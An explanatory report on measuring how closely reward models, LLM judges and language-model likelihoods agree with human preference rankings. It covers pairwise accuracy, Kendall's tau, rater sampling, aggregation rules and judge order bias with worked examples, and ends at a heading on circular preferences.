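# Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau as tests of whether a model agrees with human preferences between responses

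## What the test compares

Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau measure how closely a model's ranking of several responses matches people's ranking of them. The responses all answer the same prompt, which is a user's question or request to a language model. People state which responses they prefer, and the model under test scores or ranks the same responses. A tester then compares the responses two at a time and counts how often the model and the people favor the same one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree. Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, subtracts the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and scales the result to run from −1, for a completely reversed order, to +1, for an identical one.

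The arithmetic is short. Most of the difficulty lies in what goes into it: whose preferences, about what, and from which kind of model.

### Preferences, and why laboratories collect them

A preference here is a person's judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another to the same prompt. That person is called a rater, or an "annotator" in many papers. Raters may be paid workers, members of survey panels or volunteers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples of each, including the website Chatbot Arena, where volunteers choose between the answers of two anonymous models, and a dataset for which Meta drew 15,000 participants in five countries from the polling company YouGov.

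A rater can express a preference as a choice between two responses, as a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or as a full ranking. A ranking of four responses contains six preferences, one for each pair. The judgement is relative in every format, so a rater who puts A above B may still think both are poor.

The judgement also depends on the question that the rater answers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses a dataset in which raters could rank the same four responses to an ethical prompt twice, once by personal preference and once by what they thought would be best for the world. The two rankings can differ, so a model can match one but not the other. Because "human preference" could refer to either ranking, anyone who publishes a result should give the wording that the raters saw.

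Laboratories collect preferences because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2026) adds a practical reason in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In the training method of that name, raters compare responses, the laboratory fits a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

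A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns one number. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for such models, describes the usual recipe. Each training example is a pair of responses to one prompt, with the labels "chosen" and "rejected", and the reward model learns to predict the label through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

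P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a lead of three points raises it to 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction. A reward model's score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt, which is why careful testers compare responses within a prompt.

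A language model can learn its reward model's mistakes, so laboratories have reason to check reward models against human choices. *DualEval* (2026), a proposal for ranking language models, includes a typical check of two reward models on pairs of responses where a human had named a clear winner. The proprietary model gave the higher score to the human's choice in 73.9% of 195 coding pairs and 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs. The public model did so in 57.3% of the coding pairs and 70.8% of the mathematics pairs. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the public model's coding scores carried fairly little information about what people chose.

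Testers also use these measures to check LLM judges, which are large language models instructed to score responses or choose between them in place of human raters, usually because human raters are slow and expensive. Lambert reprints an influential set of instructions written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge must weigh qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, disregard the length and order of the responses, and finish with a verdict for one response, the other, or a tie. Such instructions do not guarantee that the verdicts resemble those of people, so a tester has to compare them with real raters' choices.

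Preferences can also show how a model's behaviour compares with public opinion. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four responses to each of a series of value-laden prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time on average, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI wanted to test the document but could only do so through one model's interpretation of it, and the company concedes that a different model might have interpreted the text differently.

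### Models that a tester can compare with people

The test can be applied to any system that ranks responses. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences in legal matters, covers three families: general-purpose language models that are only prompted to judge, language models with extra training in judging, and reward models that output a number. The first two are LLM judges as this report uses the term, but the benchmark labels all three "reward models". The terms are likely to overlap in other papers too.

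The comparison can also include an ordinary language model that hasn't been prompted to judge the responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so a tester can rank responses by their probability under the model. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) does this with five responses per prompt and reports Kendall's tau among its measures. The target order comes from a reward model, so the paper's scores reflect agreement with people only as far as that reward model agrees with people. A reader who sees "ground-truth preference ranking" in a paper should check where the ranking came from.

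*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used Spearman's correlation, a rank correlation like Kendall's tau, to compare all three kinds of system with average human scores. Over the full data, the coefficients were 0.361 for language models' own probabilities, 0.330 for reward models and 0.305 for LLM judges. On that data, at least, reward models and LLM judges, which are built for judging, did no better than the probabilities.

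### A small example

Take one prompt with four responses, A, B, C and D. Five raters rank them, best first:

| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D |
| 2 | A B C D |
| 3 | A C B D |
| 4 | D C B A |
| 5 | D C B A |

Three raters like A best and D least, and two like D best and A least. Rater 3 differs from raters 1 and 2 only in placing C above B.

Two models rank the same four responses. Model M orders them A, B, C, D, and model N orders them D, C, B, A. The models can be reward models or judges, because the test compares only their orderings.

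A pair of responses is concordant when the two rankings put it in the same order, and discordant when they put it in opposite orders. Model M and rater 3 both place A above D, so that pair is concordant. Model M places B above C and rater 3 places C above B, so that pair is discordant. Each pair counts once, however far apart its responses are ranked, so A and D count as one pair even though they are three places apart in both rankings. If either ranking ties the two responses, the pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and the tester needs a rule for it. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for instance, uses a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties, because ties are common in its data.

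Counting all six pairs for each rater gives this:

| Rater | Pairs concordant with M | Pairs concordant with N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Total, out of 30 | 17 | 13 |

### Predicting a person and recovering a group's order

Someone may run this test to find out whether the model predicts what one person will prefer, or whether it recovers the order that a group prefers on average. Published work often uses "agreement with human preferences" for both, and the example shows how much the two answers can differ.

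To measure how well model M predicts an individual rater, the tester uses the total in the table. The five raters each made six pairwise judgements, and M matches 17 of the 30, or 57%, which is not much better than a coin toss. To measure how well M recovers the group's order, the tester first merges the five rankings by averaging each response's position. This gives the order A C B D, and M matches it on five of six pairs, or 83%. Both percentages correctly describe the same model on the same data. Raters 4 and 5 were outvoted three to two on every pair but one, so the merged ranking does not reflect their preferences, and contradicting them barely lowers M's score.

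Model N matches 13 of the 30 individual judgements, only four fewer than M, but it matches the group's order on just one pair. It correctly predicts every judgement by raters 4 and 5.

Whether a tester should measure how well a model predicts individuals' preferences or the group's order depends on what the model is for. A company that tailors answers to each user needs to predict individuals, while one that ships the same default behaviour to everyone has more use for the group's order, although it then has to defend the decision to go by an average. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports the two quantities separately, and the figure for the group's order was clearly higher. A reader needs to know which of the two a number such as OpenAI's 80% measures before giving it much weight.

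A tester who compares a model with individual people can also compare the model's agreement with them to their agreement with each other. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) had five people and several AI models rank the output of eleven language models for use in online mental-health services. On average, an AI assessor's ranking was about as close to a person's as another person's was, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.54 in both cases.

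Two groups of raters can rank models identically while disagreeing on many individual comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares expert raters with crowd workers who judged the same pairs of responses from six models. In 9.2% of the comparisons, the majority of experts and the majority of the crowd chose opposite winners. The two groups still ranked the six models in the same order because the reversals cancelled out. (Six models make only fifteen pairs, so identical orders are weaker evidence of agreement than they look.) The reversals don't matter to someone who uses only the final ranking, but each one changes a label used to train a reward model on the individual comparisons.

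The minority's judgements are sometimes errors that averaging removes, since raters get tired and misread things. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) collects evidence that disagreement between raters can also come from ambiguous wording or a real difference in values, and points out that the standard training procedure still pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model. In the example, raters 4 and 5 agree with each other perfectly, which carelessness would rarely produce.

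### Agreement and correctness

A high score on either measure means that the model orders responses as these raters did, but the responses it ranks highest may still be wrong or poor. Lambert stresses that the chosen response in a preference pair is often only better than the rejected one, and that every response to a prompt may be wrong. Raters also favour answers for reasons that have little to do with quality, such as length, flattery or a familiar format. A model that has learned the same preferences will score well for matching them.

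If the prompt in the example were a factual question and only D had the right answer, model N would rank the correct response first and model M would rank it last, yet M would still agree more with the raters on both pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau. Catching this failure requires a benchmark that tests correctness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) evaluates its reward models on both kinds of benchmark. One of its test sets has 16,000 human-labeled pairs from Chatbot Arena, and another, JudgeBench, focuses on whether responses are correct.

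Many prompts have no answer key. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about an optimistic goldfish, with two decent poems to choose from. In such cases the raters' preference is about the only standard available, and agreement with it is worth measuring for its own sake. But readers easily mistake agreement with one sample of people for an objective measure of quality, as Hitzig and colleagues warn about their own scores.

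### The order of the work

Early decisions limit what the later numbers can mean, so a tester does best to work in this order:

1. Collect the raters' preferences and, if the group's order is the target, merge them into a single reference ranking.
2. Get scores or choices from the model for the same responses, and turn them into a ranking.
3. Compute pairwise accuracy.
4. Compute Kendall's tau within each prompt, and average over prompts.
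5. Work out the highest score that any model could have reached, given how much the raters disagree.
6. If a value is negative, find out whether the model really orders responses against the raters or whether someone has reversed a scale.
7. Break the average down by rater or by group of raters.
8. Check whether the agreement predicts anything of practical use, such as the quality of a language model that learns from the reward model.

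## Collecting human preferences and forming a reference ranking

The merged order in the example, A C B D, is a reference ranking, the single human order against which a tester scores a model. To produce one, a tester has to decide which prompts and responses to show, whom to ask, how many people to ask about each item, what form their answers take, and how to merge the answers. Any of these decisions can change the reference ranking and therefore the model's score.

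### Choosing prompts and responses

The prompts should resemble those the model will receive in use, since agreement on requests for poems is weak evidence of agreement on medical questions. The choice of responses matters just as much, because raters have little basis for preferring one of two nearly identical responses, and many will in effect pick at random.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want language models to use stored information about them, shows how unstable such choices can be. Participants compared two responses on a five-point scale. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. (With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.) "Slightly better" choices were especially inconsistent, so the researchers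 tested models only on pairs that participants had marked "much better".

Dropping the close pairs leaves easier ones, which raises every model's score. If one response is fluent and the other is gibberish, any competent model picks the right one, so the pair doesn't help distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. A tester mostly wants pairs that are neither this easy nor too close to call. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) had 1,152 people order countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. These lists have a true order, and the researchers chose items so that neighbours were six places apart in it, which kept the questions informative without overtaxing the raters. Responses to a prompt have no true order, but a small pilot can give a rough idea of how far apart they are. Publishing separate scores for close pairs and clear pairs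 also helps.

The choice of prompts affects how many judgements a test needs. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined large preference datasets for chat, image generation and code. Most comparisons between models showed only a small margin, and detecting it would have taken far more judgements than testers usually collect. Curated prompts, which vary less, produced larger margins. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means too few judgements, and that testers shouldn't read it as proof that two models are equally good. However, a result on curated prompts may not hold for the prompts left out.

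A tester must also decide how many responses to show per prompt. With ten responses, the example's six pairs would become 45. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) used simulated raters to test whether a reward model's accuracy better predicts how well it guides a language model when there are more responses per prompt but the same total number of comparisons. More responses helped when the reward model only had to pick the best of several finished answers, though the benefit faded quickly. They made no significant difference when the language model was trained on the reward model's scores. A tester therefore has little reason to show many more than a handful.

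### Choosing and instructing raters

A reference ranking reflects who produced it and what question they answered. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked responses. They were told to follow their own preferences, values and interests, whereas many other projects give raters a rubric. A rubric will probably make raters agree more, but the ranking then reflects how they applied the rubric, which may differ from what they like.

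Some raters have no preference but answer anyway because the task requires it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls such an answer a "non-attitude" and recommends that testers exclude it or give it less weight. If raters instead make up a preference on the spot from whatever features stand out, the paper suggests that better questions may help. If the measurement is at fault, it recommends fixing the measurement or screening the raters. Repeating a question can help detect non-attitudes, since people without a preference tend to change their answers. But a careful rater may also waver between two good responses, so one changed answer is weak evidence of a non-attitude.

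Testers usually remove some data before merging it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Testers should set the rules for removal before looking at any model's scores, because discarding raters who disagree with the model would raise its agreement. They should also shuffle the order of the responses, since some raters favour whichever one they saw or heard last.

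### How many raters to ask about each item

Suppose that 60% of a population prefers response A to response B. A tester picks three people at random and goes by the majority. The majority names the wrong response, meaning the one that most of the population likes less, if only one of the three prefers A or none does:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.352.

The tester therefore gets the pair wrong 35% of the time. Asking only one person would have given an error rate of 40%, so the two extra raters bought very little. The same calculation for larger groups, and for a population that is less divided, gives these error rates:

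| Raters | 60% of the population prefers A | 80% of the population prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 6% |
| 11 | 25% | 1% |
| 25 | 15% | under 0.1% |

Three raters may be enough for a pair of responses when a large majority of people would prefer the same one, but 25 are still too few when people are almost evenly split. Few projects use as many as 25. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 judgements on each of ten pairs per prompt, for 50 prompts, or 12,500 in total.

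The table assumes that the raters are a random sample of the population the tester cares about. If the tester recruits from a group in which most people prefer B, adding raters makes the wrong answer more likely. Hosseini and colleagues make a similar point about Condorcet's theorem, the classical argument for trusting majorities. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and when that is false, voting amplifies the error.

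Studies of speech give some idea of how many raters testers need. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that preferences about audio reached moderate reliability with three or four raters per item, and that reaching good reliability would multiply the cost of annotation by nine. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) ranked speech systems for Indian languages and needed about 200 raters for a stable order of five systems and about 100 for seven. It pooled judgements over many sentences to rank whole systems, so its rater counts don't transfer directly to ranking four responses to one prompt.

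### Dividing a budget between items and raters

On a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per prompt means covering fewer prompts. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They built a simulator fitted to five sets of human labels, covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive content and tweets about jobs. The simulator generated N items with K ratings each, along with two artificial models, one that answered as the raters did and one with added noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest total number of ratings, N × K, at which a significance test could detect that the first model was better.

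The best split depended on the measure. When the researchers scored models against the majority label, the best K was one or two raters on four of the five datasets and 100 on the fifth. When they compared the full spread of labels, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", the best K was between 40 and 240. Both measures required a modest total, with 250 to 2,500 ratings for the majority label and 250 to 1,000 for the spread. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the work for a wider audience and warn that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, but add that a test against the majority vote gains more from extra items than from extra raters.

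Pairwise accuracy is closer to the majority-label measure, and some arithmetic shows why extra items can be worth more. Suppose that the population splits 60 to 40 on every pair, and that one model picks the more popular response on 80% of pairs and another does so on 70%. With one rater per pair, the first model's expected score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%, and the second model's is 54%. With three raters per pair, the scores become 59% and 56%. The gap has grown by a factor of about 1.5. But the same budget now covers only a third as many pairs, so the random error in each score has grown by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The tester would have been better off with single ratings on more pairs. (All four scores are far below 80% and 70% because noisy references also limit how high any model can score.)

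*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly reports that rating n documents once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

Later work by the Google and Rochester group makes the rule less certain. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings instead of drawing them from fitted distributions. For accuracy against the majority label, one rater per item was still best on the toxic comments, but the best number was 40 on the chatbot conversations and 100 on the offensive content. They also accounted for each person rating many items with the same habits. With 5,000 ratings of the chatbot conversations, this raised the p-value for accuracy (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally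 good) from 0.019 to 0.045. Tests that ignore who gave which rating can therefore overstate the evidence for a difference between models, so a tester should store an identifier for every rater.

Numerical ratings seem to need even more raters. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that collecting as many as 100 could be the better use of a fixed budget.

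*Forest vs Tree* and its follow-up used labels such as "toxic" rather than preferences between responses. Their simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, whereas a reward model gives one fixed score. The researchers didn't test the predictions of *Forest vs Tree* on new data because, they say, collecting it was beyond their budget. More prompts with few raters each is still a sensible default for comparing two models by pairwise accuracy. Studying disagreement, or drawing conclusions about a single prompt, requires many raters per item.

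### Ratings, rankings and pairwise choices

A rating on a scale from 1 to 5 takes one judgement per response and records roughly how good the rater thinks it is. But people use scales differently. When experts rated paintings for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

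Asking raters to choose between two responses avoids the need for a rating scale, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of responses. The choices can also be circular, with a rater preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A full ranking prevents this, but it also hides any hesitation that would have led to circular choices. It also requires the rater to keep every response in mind at once, which is manageable for four short responses.

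The same study is a rare direct comparison of ratings with pairwise preferences. It concerns images, so its results may not hold for text. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five aesthetic qualities. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, chose between pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among the experts from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.697 for ratings and 0.795 for preferences.

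However, the rankings from preferences rest on far more judgements than those from ratings. The experts gave 3,750 ratings in about seven hours and made 45,900 pairwise judgements in about 108 hours. On each quality, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with others about 24 times. To compare the methods more evenly, the researchers converted each expert's ratings into choices on the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they chose directly and on 28.7% when the choices came from their ratings. Part of this difference may come from ties, which are common on a five-point scale. The average Kendall's tau between two experts was almost the same for both methods, at 0.532 for ratings and 0.552 for preferences.

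The study provides modest evidence that pairwise choices give a more consistent order, but they are much more expensive to collect. For audio, *Same Words, Different Judgments* recommends ratings on a continuous scale instead. Listeners tend to favour the clip they heard last, and testers can correct for this afterwards in ratings but not in either-or choices.

### Aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the raters' separate preferences into one reference ranking. Five rules are common.

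The mean rating is the average of the scores a response received. If the five raters in the example had given A scores of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, its mean rating would be 14 / 5 = 2.8. Ranking by mean rating requires scores, which the example's raters did not give, and it gives more influence to raters who use the ends of the scale.

The mean position is the average of a response's places in the rankings, and a lower value is better:

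| Response | Place given by raters 1 to 5 | Mean position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 11 / 5 = 2.2 |
| C | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 12 / 5 = 2.4 |
| B | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 13 / 5 = 2.6 |
| D | 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 14 / 5 = 2.8 |

The reference ranking is therefore A, C, B, D. The Borda count gives the same order. It awards three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last, giving A 9 points, C 8, B 7 and D 6.

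Pairwise majority treats each pair of responses as a separate vote. A beats B, C and D, C beats B and D, and B beats D, each by 3 votes to 2. Copeland's rule then ranks the responses by how many pairs they won. A won three, C two, B one and D none, so the order is again A, C, B, D.

The Bradley–Terry formula, which laboratories use to train reward models, can also combine raters' preferences. The tester finds the four scores that make the raters' 30 pairwise preferences most probable. In the example, they are about 0.31 for A, 0.10 for C, −0.10 for B and −0.31 for D. The probability that a rater prefers A to D is then 1 / (1 + e^−0.62), or 65%, and the probability for A over C is 55%. The actual share was 60% in both cases. The fitted probabilities smooth the data because each response has a single score that is used for every pair.

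Kemeny's rule picks the order that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. A C B D contradicts two raters on each of the six pairs, or 12 of the 30 preferences. A B C D contradicts 13, and none of the other 22 orders contradicts fewer than 12. The search takes much more computation as responses are added, because ten responses have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

The rules agree on this example, but they can conflict on other data, and any of them can hide a group of raters who consistently disagree with the rest. If each rater saw only some of the responses, mean position can mislead, because second place among weak responses means less than second place among strong ones. Bradley–Terry works better in that case, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the responses. Zhao and colleagues collected only half of the possible pairs and combined them in two ways, using a version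 of Bradley–Terry that allows ties and Elo, the rating system from chess. The two rankings were almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.995.

### How firm the reference ranking is

A reference ranking looks equally definite whether the raters agreed or not, so a tester should report their agreement with it. Kendall's W is easy to compute for the example. The four responses' places add up to 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the squared distances of these totals from their mean of 12.5 sum to 5. With m raters and n responses,

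W = 12 × 5 / (m² × (n³ − n)) = 60 / (25 × 60) = 0.04.

The five raters have almost no order in common, even though every aggregation rule produces one.

Another check is to leave out one rater at a time and recompute the ranking from the rest. When Zhao and colleagues did this with their experts' pairwise preferences, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.975 with the full panel's. The reference ranking in the example is far less stable. Without rater 1, the mean positions put C first, A and D tied for second, and B last. If someone who ranks the responses D C B A replaced rater 3, the reference ranking would become D C B A. Model N, which matches the current reference on one of six pairs, would match the new one on all six, and model M would match it on none.

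## Getting a ranking out of the model

To compare a model with a reference ranking, a tester needs the model's ranking of the same responses. The tester can get one in several ways, and the same language model can produce a different order with each.

### A reward model's score

The tester gives the reward model the prompt and one response, records the number that comes back, does the same for the other responses and sorts them from highest to lowest. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out how the number arises. A language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h, called a hidden representation. The reward model multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results:

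r(prompt, response) = u · h,

where u is the list of weights. If A, B, C and D receive 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.8, the ranking is A B C D, which is model M's order in the example.

The reward model scores one response at a time, so the order in which the tester submits them doesn't matter. Exact ties are rare. But sorting by score discards the size of the gaps. A lead of 0.01 ranks one response above another just as a lead of 3 does, even though the Bradley–Terry formula gives the response with the smaller lead a barely more than 50% probability of being preferred.

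The score reflects whatever features predicted the raters' choices in training, and length is often one of them. Wording can matter too. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on chat preferences and then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. The reward models became less accurate, although the responses kept roughly the same meaning. A tester can check for this by paraphrasing a sample of responses and seeing whether their order changes.

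### The probability of each response

A language model that nobody has trained to judge can still rank responses by how probable it makes them. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score an existing response, the tester feeds it in after the prompt and reads off the probability of each token that actually comes next. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, so its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is a sum:

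log P(response | prompt) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token).

Almost every term is negative, so longer responses tend to have lower sums. Many testers therefore divide by the number of tokens, and some divide by the number of characters. The choice can reverse the order:

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50 | 200 |
| Mean log-probability per token | −1.0 | −0.9 |
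| Sum | −50 | −180 |
| Characters | 250 | 800 |
| Sum divided by characters | −0.200 | −0.225 |

The short response scores higher on the sum, but the long one scores higher on the mean per token. Dividing the sum by the number of characters puts the short response ahead again, because its tokens are longer on average.

The sum shows which response the model is more likely to write word for word, and a long response has a tiny chance of that however good it is. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) uses the mean per token to reduce this advantage of short answers. But in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), the mean log-probability rose with length in texts from four language models, perhaps because later tokens are easier to predict when more text precedes them. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by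 tokens on two multiple-choice benchmarks, but some of the models did better with tokens. A tester should choose one of these scores before computing any agreement, and report whether the others change the result.

Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci (2024) built the benchmark *HumanRankEval* on this method. They took 7,000 questions from the question-and-answer sites StackExchange and StackOverflow, 500 on each of 14 topics, and kept the four top-voted answers to each. They computed the log-likelihood of every answer, divided it by the number of characters, and correlated the results with the votes. A model's score was its average correlation over all the questions.

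These scores put chat models in much the same order as the volunteers on Chatbot Arena did, with a Pearson correlation of 0.96. Pearson's correlation takes account of the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only their order, was 0.85. Both figures compare whole models, so they don't show that any one model ranked the four answers to a question as voters did. A benchmark can put models in the right order even if all of them rank answers poorly.

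The method needs token probabilities, so Gritta and colleagues had to leave out proprietary models. Some models had trained on text from the same sites, which may make familiar answers more probable. The researchers argue that uneven contamination would have lowered the correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is reasonable but indirect evidence against it.

Other results are less encouraging. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most leading models trained on human preferences gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. Razin and colleagues examined a refinement that subtracts the response's log-likelihood under a reference model, usually the same model before preference training:

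r = β × [log P(response | prompt) − log P_ref(response | prompt)],

where β is a positive constant. The subtraction should cancel some of the effect of length and stock phrases, since both models find the same text easy or hard to predict.

They trained models to favour four hand-written responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. On those responses, the likelihood-based score and an ordinary reward model were both right every time. On paraphrases, the reward model was still always right, but the likelihood-based score was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training had made particular words more probable, which can make a different wording of the same answer less probable. The weakness was specific to wording, since the likelihood-based scores did as well as reward models or better when the models moved from chat to mathematics and code. Together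 with the *Artificial Hivemind* result, where likelihood slightly outperformed both reward models and judges, this suggests that the method can work but a tester should check it on paraphrases.

### A judge that scores one response at a time

An LLM judge can rate each response on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and the tester then sorts the responses by rating. This takes one request per response and works with proprietary models. As with a reward model, the order of presentation doesn't affect the ratings. The rating measures how well a response meets the instructions given to the judge, as the judge interprets them.

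The main weakness is that judges use few distinct scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared several judges with GPT-4's preferences. Scores bunched near the top of the scale, and on a ten-point scale some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Many of the other pairs were ties.

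A judge can still produce many ties on a finer scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs were tied. If a judge in the example gave A, B and C a 4 and D a 3, it would order only three of the six pairs, and the model's accuracy would depend heavily on how the tester counted the three ties. Where the judge's token probabilities are available, the tester can break ties by using them to calculate expected scores. If the judge gives "4" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40%, the response's expected score is 4.4, which is unlikely to equal another response's exactly.

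A judge's scores can also conflict with its direct choices. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes cases where a judge gave one of two responses a lower score but preferred it in a side-by-side comparison, and attributes them mainly to the information lost on a five-point scale. Anyone who publishes a judge's agreement with people should therefore say whether the judge scored the responses or compared them directly.

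### A judge that chooses within pairs

The tester can also show the judge two responses and ask which is better. In the same study of best-of-N decisions, GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs this way and nearly always picked one response, though it could declare a tie. To turn the choices into a ranking, the tester counts each response's wins or fits Bradley–Terry scores, as with human raters. Comparing every pair among ten responses in both orders takes 90 requests, whereas rating the responses takes ten.

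Presenting each pair in both orders is worth the extra comparisons, because the ranking could otherwise depend on position alone. Suppose a judge always chooses the first response, and the tester presents every pair in alphabetical order. A then beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The judge's ranking is A B C D, which agrees with the reference ranking A C B D on five of the six pairs, although the content of the responses had no influence on it. If the tester reversed every pair, the ranking would be D C B A.

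This tendency is called order bias or position bias, and it has become much weaker in the best judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the responses in 439 pairs and counted how many verdicts changed. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when they receive an identical prompt again, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which that happened. After this correction, swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. The older models showed this bias even though the prompt told all the judges to ignore the order.

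Some recent judges still favor one position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges with each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from an even split, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on one.

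Order bias is also common in typed decision models, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues found it in all eight they tested, and swapping the order of the responses changed up to 24% of verdicts. Testers will be tempted to use these models anyway, because a typical 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much.

A judge's measured order bias depends on how the tester reads its verdict. To save money, some testers look only at the probabilities of the judge's first token. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that this exaggerates order bias, because some judges write other words before their verdict. On 924 pairs where this happened, swapping the responses changed 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token, but only 47.5% of those read from the finished text. Accuracy hardly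 changed, so the shortcut is mainly a problem for people auditing a judge for bias.

Once the tester has asked in both orders, two common ways to combine the answers are to keep a verdict only if it is the same in both orders and otherwise record a tie, or to average the judge's probabilities over the two orders. Averaging cancels the bias because each response appears once in each place. Swapping the order also shows which verdicts are more reliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' initial verdicts matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it changed, about the rate expected from coin tosses.

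Asking in both orders doesn't correct for the effect of irrelevant features of the responses, such as tone. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the better response with a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful version, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Tone affected the 2026 LLM judges to a similar degree. The emotional versions may also have been less clear, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. The 2026 judges also penalised padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded, so a tester can't assume that every judge favours longer responses.

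### Preferences that run in a circle

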